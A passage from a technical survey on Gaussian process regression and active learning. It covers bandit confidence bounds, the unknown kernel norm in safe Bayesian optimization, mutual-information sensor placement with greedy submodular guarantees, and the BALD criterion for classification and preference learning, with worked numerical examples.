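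The same thing shows up in data. The smallest squared norm of any function that fits n exact readings is yᵀK⁻¹y, which also appears in the data-fit term of the marginal likelihood. When the readings come from a draw from the prior, this quantity averages n, so fitting a hundred readings takes a norm of about 10, and fitting ten thousand takes a norm of about 100.

"The right kernel" therefore has two meanings, because the calibration argument requires the function to be as rough as a typical draw from the Gaussian process, while the worst-case argument requires it to be smoother than that, by half a derivative for a Matérn kernel with one input. Kanagawa and colleagues regard the gap as small because the draws belong to a slightly larger function space of the same kind. They also point out that Gaussian process regression with a Matérn kernel converges to the true function at the best possible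 rate when the function is as rough as the draws, even though it lies outside the kernel's own space.

### Confidence bounds from bandit theory

In a bandit problem, someone repeatedly chooses an input and receives a noisy payoff, aiming for a large total. Srinivas and colleagues studied a rule that always picks the input with the highest upper confidence limit. To analyse it, they needed confidence limits that hold at every input and after every reading, for a fixed function with a finite norm.

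Their theorem assumes that the signal variance is at most 1 and that no measurement error exceeds σₙ. With probability at least 1 − δ, at every input and for every number of readings t, the error of the posterior mean is at most √βₜ₊₁ posterior standard deviations, where

βₜ = 2‖f‖² + 300 γₜ ln³(t/δ)

The quantity γₜ is the maximum information gain, the largest reduction in entropy about the function that any t readings could bring. For readings at particular inputs the gain is

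½ log |I + K/σₙ²|

The information that a set of noisy readings gives about the function is a sum with one term per reading, ½ log(1 + v/σₙ²), where v is the predictive variance at that input just before the reading and σₙ² is the noise variance. With a squared-exponential kernel of signal variance 1 and lengthscale 1, and a noise variance of 0.1, a reading at x = 0 gives 1.20 nats and a second reading at x = 1 gives another 1.02.

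The information gain appears in the multiplier because noise in a reading can cause error only where the reading still changes the model's predictions. In the proof, each squared measurement error is weighted by v/(v + σₙ²), so an error at an input where v is already small adds almost nothing, whereas in the worst-case version every reading adds about 1. Srinivas and colleagues show that for the squared-exponential kernel with d inputs, γₜ grows no faster than (log t)^(d+1). Their bound for the Matérn-3/2 kernel with one input is t^0.4 log t, which grows faster but still much more slowly than t.

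The multiplier is far too large to use. With the two readings above and δ = 0.05, it is more than 200, and the interval at x = 0.5 extends at least 63 either side of the prediction. With a signal variance of 1, a function of norm 1 always stays between −1 and 1, so the interval is much wider than the range known without any data. The paper aimed to prove that the average shortfall in payoff goes to zero, and the constants did not matter for that. Even in its simulations with functions drawn from the prior, where the theory prescribes a smaller β, dividing β by 5 gave better results.

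Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, reduced the multiplier to a practical size. They replaced the maximum information gain with a quantity computed from the inputs actually measured. If the model's noise variance λ is 1 or more, their multiplier is

B + R √(log |K + λI| − 2 log δ)

Here B is an upper limit on the function's norm and R limits the scale of the real measurement noise, which need not match λ. The tests used 50 random functions per kernel, with 10,000 datasets of 50 readings for each function. For a permitted failure rate of 10%, the average multiplier was 4.20 with the squared-exponential kernel and 4.33 with the Matérn kernel. For 0.01%, the averages were 4.88 and 4.98. The intervals contained the whole function in every dataset, although a 10% failure rate would have permitted 1,000 failures per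 function, so the bound is still conservative.

### The unknown norm

Calculating B requires knowing how complicated the function is before measuring it, because the data cannot supply an upper limit on that complexity. In *Robust Uncertainty Bounds in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, Scharnhorst, Maddalena and colleagues (2021) point out that for any finite dataset and any proposed error limit, the space contains a function that fits the data and breaks the limit. The norm of the fitted function is only a lower limit on the true norm.

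Expert knowledge doesn't readily supply a limit on the norm either. An engineer may know a machine's maximum speed or the greatest slope of its response, but *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports that there is no known way to turn typical engineering knowledge into such a limit. Guessing too high makes the intervals too wide to be useful, and guessing too low makes them unsafe.

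In practice many engineers replace the theoretical multiplier with a fixed constant, which voids the guarantee. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) tested such shortcuts on SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a system by trying only settings whose lower confidence limit is above a safety threshold. In simulations the function sometimes fell outside the confidence intervals, and SafeOpt then tried unsafe settings.

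Wenzel and colleagues propose estimating the norm from exact readings of the function. They fit the function on increasingly dense grids, track the norm of the fit as it levels off, and extrapolate to its limit. The function must be somewhat smoother than membership in the space requires, and the method covers kernels of finite smoothness, such as the Matérn, but not the squared-exponential.

### Few hyperparameters

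Even before the bandit bounds, people who fit Gaussian processes had a practical reason to trust them, because fitting sets very few numbers. A kernel with one lengthscale for each of the robot arm's 21 inputs has only 23 hyperparameters, counting the signal and noise variances, for tens of thousands of examples. The marginal likelihood averages over all the functions the kernel allows, so fitting never selects a single function that happens to match the noise.

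Likelihood theory gives a rough measure of how much the hyperparameters can overfit. If there are enough data to determine every hyperparameter, the maximised log marginal likelihood exceeds its value at the true hyperparameters by about half a nat per hyperparameter, on average. For three hyperparameters the excess is about 1.5 nats on average, however large the dataset. Deep kernels lose this protection because they add a neural network's weights, often many thousands of them, to the hyperparameters.

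This argument is weaker than the theorems because there can be little evidence for a lengthscale, as in the two-reading example. The theorems do not cover this case because they take the kernel as given. Fiedler and colleagues call the treatment of fitted hyperparameters an important open question.

### A suitable kernel

All four arguments depend on a suitable kernel, and none provides a way to find one. The marginal likelihood only compares hyperparameters within a kernel family that someone has already chosen.

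The squared-exponential kernel has an especially restrictive function space. With a lengthscale of 1, the bump exp(−x²/2a²) has norm 1 when its width a is 1, and 1.23 when a is 2. The norm grows without limit as a falls towards 0.707, and at or below that width the bump is outside the function space. The norm-based bounds therefore do not cover a smooth bump only 30% narrower than the kernel. Choosing too short a lengthscale does less harm, because the space for a short lengthscale contains every function in the space for a longer one.

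Smoother kernels can give narrower error bars, so someone who picks one for a rough function can end up with a worse model and more confidence in it. Tests since 2015 have measured how often the true value falls outside the intervals in such cases.

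## Choosing the next measurement in regression, 1956–2010

When the kernel suits the function, the predictive variance can also guide where to measure next, as in the technician's choice between the 2 km and 40 km marks. Cohn, Ghahramani and Jordan (1996), in *Active Learning with Statistical Models*, use the term active learning for any setting in which a learner's actions or queries influence which data join its training set. The choice of measurement matters most when data are slow or expensive to collect. They note that in industry a single training point can take days to gather and cost thousands of dollars.

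### Expected information gain

Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, used Claude Shannon's work on information to measure the value of an experiment. This measure, now called expected information gain, is the average reduction in entropy about the unknown function f that a new reading y would bring. It depends on what the experimenter knows beforehand, expressed as a prior distribution. Lindley meant it for experiments whose purpose is to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision.

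gain = H[f] − average over y of H[f | y]

This form is awkward, because a function has infinitely many unknown values and each possible y leads to a different posterior. But the information that y gives about f equals the information that f gives about y, since both are the average of log [p(f, y) / (p(f) p(y))]. This shared quantity is the mutual information between f and y. The gain is therefore also

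gain = H[y] − average over f of H[y | f]

which involves only the entropy of a single reading. Harikumar, Katt and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty*, credit this version to a 2011 paper that used it for classification.

For a Gaussian process both entropies are simple. Let v be the predictive variance at the input and σₙ² the noise variance. Before the reading, y is Gaussian with variance v + σₙ², so its entropy is ½ log(2πe(v + σₙ²)). If someone knew the function, only the noise would remain, with entropy ½ log(2πeσₙ²). The difference is

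gain = ½ log(1 + v/σₙ²)

In the two-reading example, with readings at x = 0 and x = 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, the predictive variance is 0.087 at x = 0.5 and 0.978 at x = 3. Another reading would provide 0.31 nats of information about the function at x = 0.5 and 1.19 nats at x = 3.

If the noise is the same everywhere, the information gain rises with the predictive variance v, so the best single reading is where v is greatest. This rule is called maximum-variance sampling. If the noise varies, the best reading is where the ratio v/σₙ² is greatest. With a noise variance of 1.2 at x = 3 and 0.1 at x = 0.5, a reading at 0.5 would give slightly more information, even though the function is already well known there. Uneven noise is common in simulation. *Principled Design of Expected Improvement for Continuous Simulation Optimization* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of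 simulated queues, whose output scatters much more when the queue is nearly saturated.

MacKay's *Information-Based Objective Functions for Active Data Selection* (1992) applied Lindley's idea to machine learning. MacKay derived separate criteria for learning the model's parameters, learning the function's values in a region of interest, and deciding which of two models is right. The criterion for the parameters again selects the point of greatest variance. MacKay warned that all three criteria assume the hypothesis space is correct, which "may prove to be their main weakness".

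### Average variance over a region

Information about the whole function includes information about regions where no predictions are needed. Cohn and colleagues instead sought to minimize the average variance over the inputs where the learner will have to make predictions. Their procedure draws reference points from the distribution of those inputs, calculates the average variance that would remain at these points after each candidate query, and picks the candidate with the lowest average.

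For a Gaussian process this takes one more use of the conditioning formula. If c(z, x) is the posterior covariance between the function's values at a reference point z and a candidate x, a reading at x lowers the variance at z by

c(z, x)² / (v(x) + σₙ²)

A candidate therefore scores well if it has high covariance with many reference points, but its score is divided by its own variance.

Suppose someone has the readings at 0 and 1 and wants to predict the function between 0 and 4. The table uses nine reference points, spaced 0.5 apart from 0 to 4. The average variance at these points is 0.554 before the next reading.

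| Next reading at | Variance there now | Information gain (nats) | Average variance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.087 | 0.31 | 0.542 |
| 2.5 | 0.880 | 1.14 | 0.274 |
| 3 | 0.978 | 1.19 | 0.236 |
| 3.5 | 0.998 | 1.20 | 0.252 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 1.20 | 0.326 |

Maximum-variance sampling picks x = 4, at the edge of the region, while the average-variance rule picks x = 3. The two readings provide almost the same amount of information about the function, but half of the information from the reading at 4 concerns inputs beyond 4. Maximum-variance sampling therefore wastes queries on the boundary, because points there are far from the existing data and the formula counts information about inputs outside the region in full.

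Cohn and colleagues tested their rule on a simulated robot arm, where the task was to predict the tip's position from two joint angles with added noise. Each run started from one random example, and at every step the learner chose among 64 random candidates using 64 reference points. They used two models other than Gaussian processes, a mixture of 60 Gaussians and a locally weighted regression, which fits a linear model to the data near each query. Averaged over 10 runs, the mixture's mean squared error was consistently about a third of its error with randomly chosen examples. The locally weighted regression also had a significantly lower error than with random examples.

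The rule only reduces variance, so it works if variance makes up most of the error. Cohn and colleagues assumed this, but said that ignoring the learner's bias could lead to significant errors. In a Gaussian process, a long lengthscale that smooths away a spike causes such a bias, which the predictive variance does not include.

### Placing sensors

Sensor placement is the same problem, except that it involves choosing a whole set of locations, often before the sensors return any data. A common practice in spatial statistics was to add sensors one at a time at the location of highest entropy, which for a Gaussian process means highest variance. In *Near-Optimal Sensor Placements in Gaussian Processes*, Krause, Singh and Guestrin (2008) argued for maximizing the mutual information between the readings at the chosen locations and those at all the other locations, a criterion that the statisticians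 Caselton and Zidek had proposed in 1984.

The entropy rule also has a sensible derivation, so its difference from mutual information is surprising. The joint entropy of the sensor locations and the entropy that remains at the other locations add up to a fixed total, so choosing the set of sensors with the highest joint entropy leaves the least entropy elsewhere. But a sensor can lower the remaining entropy just by removing its own location from the unmeasured set. The entropy rule would put a sensor at a location whose temperature varies a lot but is uncorrelated with the temperature anywhere else, even though that sensor would add no mutual information because it would reveal nothing about other locations.

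At each step, the mutual-information rule picks the candidate with the largest value of

½ log(variance given the sensors so far / variance given all the other unsensed locations)

Both variances include the noise. The numerator is large for candidates that the existing sensors do not predict, and the denominator is small for candidates that their neighbours predict well. With the kernel and noise of the two-reading example, three possible locations at 0, 0.5 and 1 all have the same variance before anyone places a sensor, so the entropy rule ranks them equally. A sensor in the middle has a mutual information of 0.89 nats with the other two locations, against 0.55 nats for a sensor at either end.

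Krause and colleagues tested the criteria on two datasets:

- Temperatures from 46 sensors in an Intel laboratory in Berkeley, recorded every 30 seconds. Three days of data served for training and the next two for testing.
- Daily rainfall from 1949 to 1994 in 167 areas of Washington and Oregon, about 50 km apart. The first two-thirds of the record served for training and the rest for testing.

For both the temperature and rainfall data, a few locations were chosen with each criterion, and the error was measured in predicting the others. Mutual information gave lower errors than entropy in almost every comparison, and for rainfall the entropy criterion often needed several more sensors to reach the same accuracy. The entropy criterion placed its sensors nearer the borders. When each criterion was used to place 22 temperature sensors, the model's variance was significantly lower almost everywhere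 with the mutual-information placement.

Mutual information did not always outperform the classical design criteria, which minimise the estimation error at chosen target locations. On a subsample of 111 rainfall areas, one of these criteria, D-optimality, did slightly better, though it had the advantage of being optimised for exactly the locations used for scoring. With all 167 areas, mutual information again did better.

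These tests favoured any method that relies on a good kernel. In the comparison with entropy, Krause and colleagues chose placements and made predictions using covariances estimated from training data at every location, including those they then treated as having no sensor. They left error bars off their results because successive readings were correlated, which would have made the bars too narrow.

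Krause and colleagues compared a stationary kernel with one that could vary across the space. For temperature, the varying kernel did about as well with data from 10 sensors as the stationary kernel did with 40. For rainfall, the varying kernel with 20 sensors beat the stationary one with 160.

Caselton and colleagues objected to mutual information in 1992 because it requires an accurate model of every location, while entropy requires one only for the locations with sensors. Krause and colleagues replied that methods for estimating such models had improved enough to meet this requirement. Their results support this for areas with a dense pilot network, but the argument is weaker when there are only a few readings and the lengthscale is a guess.

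The boundary problem also grows with the number of inputs. On a grid with ten points per side, 20% of the points lie on the boundary with one input, 36% with two and 89% with ten. With few inputs and many readings, wasted boundary measurements matter less because maximum-variance sampling soon has to fill in the interior. Wang and colleagues note that when the goal is to find a function's maximum and only the final recommendation counts, this strategy even converges at close to the best possible rate for common kernels.

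Krause, McMahan and colleagues (2008), in *Robust Submodular Observation Selection*, developed an algorithm for other goals, such as minimising the largest variance remaining at any location, which suits someone who needs to avoid a bad prediction anywhere. More recently, Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, proposed measuring information about predictions instead of parameters.

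### Diminishing returns and the greedy guarantee

Choosing the best set of k sensors is much harder than choosing the best single one. There are about a billion ways to choose 5 of 167 locations. Krause and colleagues proved that finding the set with the highest mutual information is NP-complete, so an efficient exact method probably doesn't exist. The practical alternative is a greedy algorithm, which adds the best location at each step and never removes one.

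Greedy selection works well here because information gain about the function is submodular, meaning it has diminishing returns. A reading adds at least as much information to a small set of readings as to a larger set that contains the small one. In the two-reading example, the reading at x = 1 adds 1.20 nats on its own and 1.02 nats after the reading at x = 0. The gain from a reading is ½ log(1 + v/σₙ²), where v is the predictive variance, and at fixed hyperparameters more data never raise v.

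Nemhauser and colleagues proved in 1978 that diminishing returns limit how far the greedy algorithm can fall behind, provided that extra readings never lower the total. The argument goes like this:

1. Let G be the gain of the best possible set of k readings. Adding that whole set to the greedy algorithm's current set would bring the total to at least G.
2. Because of diminishing returns, the separate gains of those k readings, each added alone to the current set, sum to at least the current shortfall from G. At least one of them therefore closes 1/k of the shortfall.
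3. The greedy algorithm picks a reading at least that good, so the shortfall shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − 1/k at each step.
4. After k steps the shortfall is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ G, which is always less than G/e.

Choosing readings greedily achieves at least 75% of the best possible gain for two readings, 67% for five, and 1 − 1/e (about 63%) for any number.

With constant noise, this guarantee covers maximum-variance sampling, as long as the goal is information about the function. Krause and colleagues point out that the theorem does not apply to entropy itself, because the entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative, so adding a sensor can lower the total. Subtracting the entropy of the noise from the entropy of each reading turns the total into the information gain, which never falls as sensors are added, and leaves the choice of points unchanged. Maximum-variance sampling is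 therefore provably close to optimal for this goal, and the goal is also the reason it wastes measurements on the boundary.

Mutual information between sensed and unsensed locations is submodular, but it falls back to zero if every location has a sensor, because nothing is left to predict. Krause and colleagues showed that it rises almost steadily as long as the grid of possible locations is fine enough compared with the number of sensors, and the 63% guarantee then holds up to a small error. On 16 of the temperature locations, where they could bound the optimum, the greedy algorithm was never more than 5% below the optimum for one to five sensors.

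Diminishing returns also save computation. A candidate's score can only fall as the set grows, so an old score is an upper limit on the current one, and the algorithm can skip any candidate whose old score is too low. For 50 rainfall sensors, this cut the number of score calculations from 7,125 to 1,172 and the running time from 41.3 to 8.7 seconds. Heavy computation has still limited the criterion's use, because the number of operations in each exact evaluation grows with the cube of the number of candidate locations. Jakkala, O'Kane and Akella (2026), in *Schur-MI*, report that robot planners often replace mutual information with substitutes that need less computation. Their method reuses parts of the calculation, which made it as much as 12.7 times faster on maps of underwater terrain.

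### Planning the whole design in advance

All of these criteria depend on the predictive variance, which does not depend on the measured values when the hyperparameters are fixed. An experimenter can therefore choose every location before taking any readings. Krause and colleagues note that adjusting the plan after each reading has no advantage over choosing all the locations in advance.

That is convenient for anyone who has to install 20 sensors in one visit or run 20 experiments in parallel. The planner also knows beforehand how much each extra sensor would reduce the variance, and can use this to decide how many to buy. The plan can also allow for breakdowns. Krause and colleagues show that if each sensor has a 90% chance of working, the expected mutual information is at least 90% of what it would be with no failures.

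But choosing the whole design before seeing any readings means ignoring evidence that the model is wrong. When the readings at 0 and 1 were 1 and −1, refitting the lengthscale raised the variance at x = 0.5 about tenfold. This increased the information from a reading there from 0.31 to 1.14 nats, nearly as much as the 1.20 nats available far from the data. Someone who had fixed the design beforehand with a lengthscale of 1 would leave the midpoint unmeasured, despite the evidence from the readings on either side that the function changes quickly there.

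How well planning ahead works therefore depends on how well the hyperparameters are known. After a pilot study with dozens of sensors and thousands of readings, planning everything at once works nearly as well as planning in steps. With a new function and a guessed lengthscale, the early readings are also the only evidence about the kernel, and Krause and colleagues expect a sequential strategy to predict better. They also suggest averaging the mutual information over a prior on the hyperparameters. The average still has diminishing returns and, under further conditions, the greedy guarantee still holds, but the predictive distributions no longer have exact formulas. Krause and Guestrin compared the best sequential strategy with the best fixed plan in 2007, and the bound they proved depends mainly on how uncertain the hyperparameters are. In optimisation, rules that use the measured values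 are older. Expected improvement, which dates from 1998, picks the input expected to improve most on the best value found so far, as Wang and colleagues explain.

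## Bayesian active learning by disagreement for classification, 2011

The regression rules for choosing a measurement need only the predictive variance and the noise variance, which are both known in advance if the hyperparameters are fixed. Classification, which predicts a category such as malignant or benign, is harder because the noise in a label depends on the unknown function and the posterior is no longer Gaussian. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) found a practical way to calculate the expected information gain for a Gaussian process classifier. They called the method Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD.

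### Labels instead of measurements

A Gaussian process classifier for two classes, 0 and 1, starts with a latent function f that nobody observes. It has a Gaussian process prior and can take any value. The classifier turns that value into a probability:

P(label 1 at x) = Φ(f(x))

Here Φ(f) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is less than f. A latent value of 0 gives label 1 a probability of 50%, a value of 2 gives it 98%, and a value of −2 gives it 2%. This model is called the probit classifier.

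A label with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 where f is 0 and 0.02 where f is 2. Because this noise depends on the unknown f, we cannot divide by it in advance as we can in regression.

A label of 1 multiplies the prior density of f by the S-shaped curve Φ(f), which makes the posterior lopsided. After many labels the posterior has no exact formula, so the usual methods replace it with a Gaussian. *Fast Sparse Gaussian Process Methods*, by Lawrence, Seeger and Herbrich, uses assumed density filtering for classifiers. This method adds the labels one at a time and after each one fits a Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the lopsided distribution.

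In this approximation the variance depends on which label is observed. Suppose f has mean 2 and variance 1 at some input, so that label 1 is likely. The variance falls to 0.87 if the label is 1 and to 0.58 if it is 0. Unlike in regression, an experimenter can't plan a whole set of queries in advance, because the best next query depends on the labels so far.

For class labels, the counterpart of maximum-variance sampling is maximum-entropy sampling, which queries the input whose label has the highest entropy. Sebastiani and Wynn (2000), in *Maximum entropy sampling and optimal Bayesian experimental design*, showed that under suitable conditions this is equivalent to minimising the expected entropy of the parameters. Constant noise, as in regression, is a sufficient condition.

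Maximum-entropy sampling can fail badly in classification. Suppose a clinic wants to train a two-class classifier on medical scans, some of which are so blurred that a radiologist can only guess their labels. Each of those labels is as random as a coin flip, so its entropy is one bit, the maximum for two classes. Maximum-entropy sampling would keep sending the radiologist blurred scans, even though labelling one would not make the next label any easier to predict.

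### From entropies of functions to entropies of labels

As in regression, it is awkward to calculate the information gain from a label as a drop in the entropy of f. Earlier methods used the entropy of a Gaussian or low-dimensional approximation to f. The direct calculation also needs a new posterior for each possible label of each candidate. With 1,000 unlabelled examples and two classes, choosing a single query takes 2,000 posterior updates.

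Houlsby and colleagues avoided both problems by using the other form of the gain, which follows from the symmetry of mutual information:

gain = H[y] − average over f of H[y | f]

Every entropy is now that of a single label. For a label with probability p it is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

in bits, and one posterior serves for all 1,000 candidates. Maximum-entropy sampling uses the first term alone. The second term is the observation noise.

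The score is high where the overall prediction is uncertain but each plausible function is confident, which means the functions disagree about the label. For a blurred scan, every plausible function gives a probability near 50%, so both terms are close to one bit and the score is close to zero.

The idea of querying where models disagree was almost twenty years old in 2011. Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky studied it for labels without noise in *Query by Committee*. They drew an even number of classifiers at random from those consistent with the labels so far, and queried an input on which the votes split equally. Without noise the second term of the gain is zero, so the information in a label equals its entropy, which is one bit when the query divides the consistent classifiers exactly in half.

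In one example, a player has to locate a hidden number between 0 and 1 by naming numbers and hearing "higher" or "lower". If the player names numbers at random, more and more of them fall outside the interval that is still possible, so the information per question goes to zero and the error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of questions. When a committee chooses the questions, the information per question stays constant and the error shrinks exponentially. BALD extends this to noisy labels by subtracting the uncertainty due to noise from the total predictive uncertainty.

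### A formula for the probit classifier

Suppose an approximate posterior gives f(x) a Gaussian distribution with mean m and variance v. The first term of the score needs the overall probability of label 1. Since Φ(f) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable e is less than f, the overall probability is that of f − e being positive. The difference f − e is Gaussian with mean m and variance v + 1, so

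P(label 1) = Φ(m / √(v + 1))

and the first term is h of this number.

The second term is the average of h(Φ(f)) over the Gaussian distribution of f, and that integral has no closed form. Houlsby and colleagues replace the curve h(Φ(f)) with one that does integrate. Near f = 0, Φ(f) is approximately ½ + f/√(2π), and h(½ + δ) is approximately 1 − 2δ²/ln 2. Together these give

h(Φ(f)) ≈ 1 − f²/(π ln 2)

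The bell-shaped curve exp(−f²/(π ln 2)) starts the same way, and like the true curve it is symmetric and falls to zero on both sides. The two curves differ by at most about 0.003 bits, and they differ most near f = ±2.05.

Now set C = √(π ln 2 / 2), which is about 1.043. The bell curve becomes exp(−f²/2C²), a Gaussian density with variance C² apart from a constant factor. Averaging it over another Gaussian adds the variances, and the complete score is

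h(Φ(m / √(v + 1))) − C / √(v + C²) × exp(−m² / (2(v + C²)))

Computing this for each candidate requires only m and v. For most kernels in use, the score also varies smoothly with x, so one can search for the best input with gradients when there is no fixed list of candidates.

The table gives the score for four combinations of posterior mean and variance, with all entropies in bits.

| Posterior mean | Posterior variance | Probability of label 1 | Entropy of the label | Average entropy given the function | Score |
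|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.463 | 0.537 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.81 | 0.692 | 0.312 | 0.380 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.160 | 0.161 | −0.002 |

Maximum-entropy sampling scores the top two rows equally. In the top row, 95% of the plausible functions give label 1 a probability between 42% and 58%, so they agree that the label is nearly a coin flip. Reaching a variance that small would take around 160 labels at the same input, split evenly between the classes. In the second row, where the variance is 4, the plausible probabilities run from almost 0% to almost 100%, and one label rules out many of the functions. BALD also scores the third row far above the first, although the third row's label is easier to predict.

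The negative score in the last row is an error from the bell-curve approximation, since a true information gain cannot be negative. The exact value is about 0.001 bits. Errors of this size can reorder candidates that would provide almost no information, but they hardly affect the choice of the best one.

When the mean is 0 and v is small, the BALD score nearly equals the regression formula ½ log₂(1 + v/σₙ²) with a noise variance σₙ² of π/2. For v = 0.01, both give 0.005 bits. For v = 4, the regression formula gives 0.91 bits and BALD gives 0.54, because a yes-or-no label carries less information than a measurement on a continuous scale.

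### What the approximations cost

The formula depends on two approximations, the Gaussian posterior and the bell curve. Houlsby and colleagues tested each on a cancer dataset from the UCI repository, a public collection of benchmark data. They calculated the information gain of each candidate by lengthy simulation and treated the results as exact. They then used each approximation to choose a candidate and recorded, as a percentage, how much less information that candidate gave than the best one. The figures after ± are standard deviations.

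| Method for the posterior | Average entropy by simulation | Average entropy by the bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0 | 0.16 ± 0.05 |
| Expectation propagation | 7.51 ± 2.51 | 7.43 ± 2.40 |
| Laplace approximation | 41.57 ± 4.02 | 40.45 ± 3.67 |

The choice of Gaussian approximation to the posterior matters far more than the bell curve, which adds almost no error. Expectation propagation refines assumed density filtering by going over the labels several times, while the Laplace approximation centres a Gaussian on the peak of the posterior and sets its width from the curvature there. The mean of a skewed posterior is away from its peak, so the Laplace approximation can put the Gaussian in the wrong place and make it too narrow. For a latent value with prior mean 0 and variance 4, a single label of 1 gives an exact posterior with mean 1.43 and variance 1.96. Expectation propagation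 matches both values in this one-label case, while the Laplace approximation gives a mean of 1.06 and a variance of 1.66.

The 42% comes from a single dataset and may not carry over to others, but the ranking agrees with Kuss and Rasmussen's earlier comparison of the two methods. BALD works with any method that supplies a mean and a variance, and Houlsby and colleagues used expectation propagation in the rest of their experiments.

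### Tests against other methods

The main experiments compared BALD with eight other methods, one of which, query by committee, appeared with both 2 and 100 members. Each method picked one example at a time from a fixed pool, received its label, and was scored on a separate test set. There were three kinds of data:

- Three artificial sets. One has a block of noisy points on the boundary between the classes, one has a block of uninformative points far from the boundary, and one resembles a checkerboard, with separate islands of the same class.
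- Eight UCI classification sets, one of which, a set of letters, supplied two tasks: telling E from F and D from P.
- Three regression sets converted into preferences between pairs of items.

BALD was the best or among the best on every dataset, though some rival usually matched it on any given one. To summarise the classification results, Houlsby and colleagues counted how many more labels than BALD each method needed to reach 97.5% of the performance available from labelling the whole pool. The closest rival, a 2003 method by Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty, needed a median of 1.4 more labels than BALD. Its interquartile range included zero, so the two were about equal. But that method needs access to the test inputs, and it updates the posterior for every possible label of every candidate. Maximum-entropy sampling and query by committee were also close, although their interquartile ranges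 lay entirely above zero.

The noisy block shows why the methods' results differ. Maximum-entropy sampling did poorly there for the same reason as with the blurred scans. Query by committee has the same flaw once labels are noisy, because votes record only the predicted label, not the confidence behind it. In the top row of the score table, half of the plausible functions put the probability of label 1 slightly above 50% and half slightly below, so the committee splits evenly, which is the maximum disagreement possible in a vote.

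The informative vector machine of Lawrence and colleagues failed in a different way. They designed it to shrink a large labelled dataset, and on a task with 59,000 handwritten digits it needed only 820 to 2,740 of them, depending on the digit, to match the accuracy of a standard classifier. It scores each example by the actual drop in entropy, so it needs to see the label first. Lawrence and colleagues pointed out that active learning has to use the expected drop instead. In the noisy block, where the labels were a mixture, the method favoured points from one class, and the entropy fell quickly only because the sample was one-sided.

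Tong and Koller (2001) developed another of the rival methods in *Support Vector Machine Active Learning with Applications to Text Classification*. A support vector machine separates the classes with a boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest examples, and their method tries to shrink the set of boundaries that fit the labels. In its simplest form, it queries the example nearest the current boundary. It has no term for label noise, so it has no means of avoiding a noisy block that lies on the boundary. Its results varied greatly between the real datasets and depended on which approximation it used.

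*Selective Supervision* (Kapoor, Horvitz and Basu, 2007) chose labels to reduce the cost of mistakes rather than to gain information. Its example was sorting voicemail, where someone has to listen to each message to label it. The criterion adds up the expected cost of misclassifying both the labelled and the unlabelled points, and compares the saving from a new label with the price of obtaining it. This has practical advantages, such as letting the learner stop when no label is worth its price. But a learner can keep the error on labelled points low by asking only about easy ones. Houlsby and colleagues found that minimising this error alone usually led to "safe" queries that taught the model little, and that the full criterion could fail in the same way when the labelled points had too much weight. A learner that makes safe queries avoids noisy points, but it also avoids informative ones.

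Houlsby and colleagues built the artificial sets to expose how each method fails, and the sets do this well, but they provide little evidence of how often such noise occurs. On many of the real sets, maximum-entropy sampling did as well as BALD, which Houlsby and colleagues take as a sign that those sets are mostly free of noise. The clearest evidence for subtracting the noise therefore comes from the artificial sets, which were designed to contain it.

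### Hyperparameters as targets or nuisances

BALD sometimes made poor choices in its first few queries, most visibly on one of the preference datasets. Houlsby and colleagues suggest that the fixed hyperparameters may be the cause. They fixed them to make the comparison fair to methods that cannot learn hyperparameters, but with few labels the model may then overfit and lead BALD to query odd points.

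Before any labels arrive, a zero-mean classifier with a stationary kernel gives every input the same score, so the first query is arbitrary. After that, the choice depends heavily on the lengthscale. Suppose the kernel is squared-exponential with signal variance 4, and the input x = 0 has label 1. With a lengthscale of 1, another label at x = 0 would give 0.30 bits of information, a label at x = 1 would give 0.46, and a label far away would give 0.54. With a lengthscale of 3, a label at x = 1 would give only 0.33 bits, because the label at x = 0 already provides more information about that input.

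The simple remedy is to label a few random examples first and fit the hyperparameters to them. A more thorough one is to keep a whole distribution over hyperparameters, using the same kind of simulation that Williams and Rasmussen used in regression, though this takes much more computation. The experimenter must then decide what the queries should be informative about. Call the quantities of interest θ and everything else a nuisance. The score becomes

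gain about θ = H[y] − average over θ of H[y | θ]

where the probability of y given θ is an average over the nuisances. Houlsby and colleagues list three possibilities: treating the hyperparameters as nuisances, including them among the targets with the function, or making them the only targets and treating the function as the nuisance.

For a probit classifier, the first two give the same score because a label depends on the hyperparameters, such as the lengthscale, only through f. They can differ in regression, where the noise variance affects a reading even when the function is known.

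The best queries are quite different when the hyperparameters are the only targets. In the example with label 1 at x = 0, suppose that lengthscales of 1 and 3 are equally likely, which a single label does not change. At x = 2, the probability of label 1 is 53% with the shorter lengthscale and 72% with the longer one. A label there would provide 0.49 bits about the function, of which 0.03 are about the lengthscale. Far from x = 0, a label would provide 0.54 bits about the function but none about the lengthscale, since the probability is 50% with either lengthscale. Someone who wants predictions would therefore query far away, while someone who wants to know the lengthscale would query near x = 2. Learning the lengthscales is useful in itself when the aim is to find out which inputs matter, as on the simulated robot arm.

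### Turning comparisons into classification

People often find it easier to say which of two things they prefer than to score each one. Preference learning uses such comparisons. Houlsby and colleagues showed that preference learning is classification with a special kernel, so BALD applies to it without change.

The model, which Chu and Ghahramani proposed in 2005, gives each item u a latent value f(u), with a Gaussian process prior on f. A person prefers u to v if f(u) plus some Gaussian noise exceeds f(v) plus separate noise of the same size. The difference between the two noise terms is Gaussian with variance 2σ², where σ² is the variance of each, so

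P(u preferred to v) = Φ((f(u) − f(v)) / (√2 σ))

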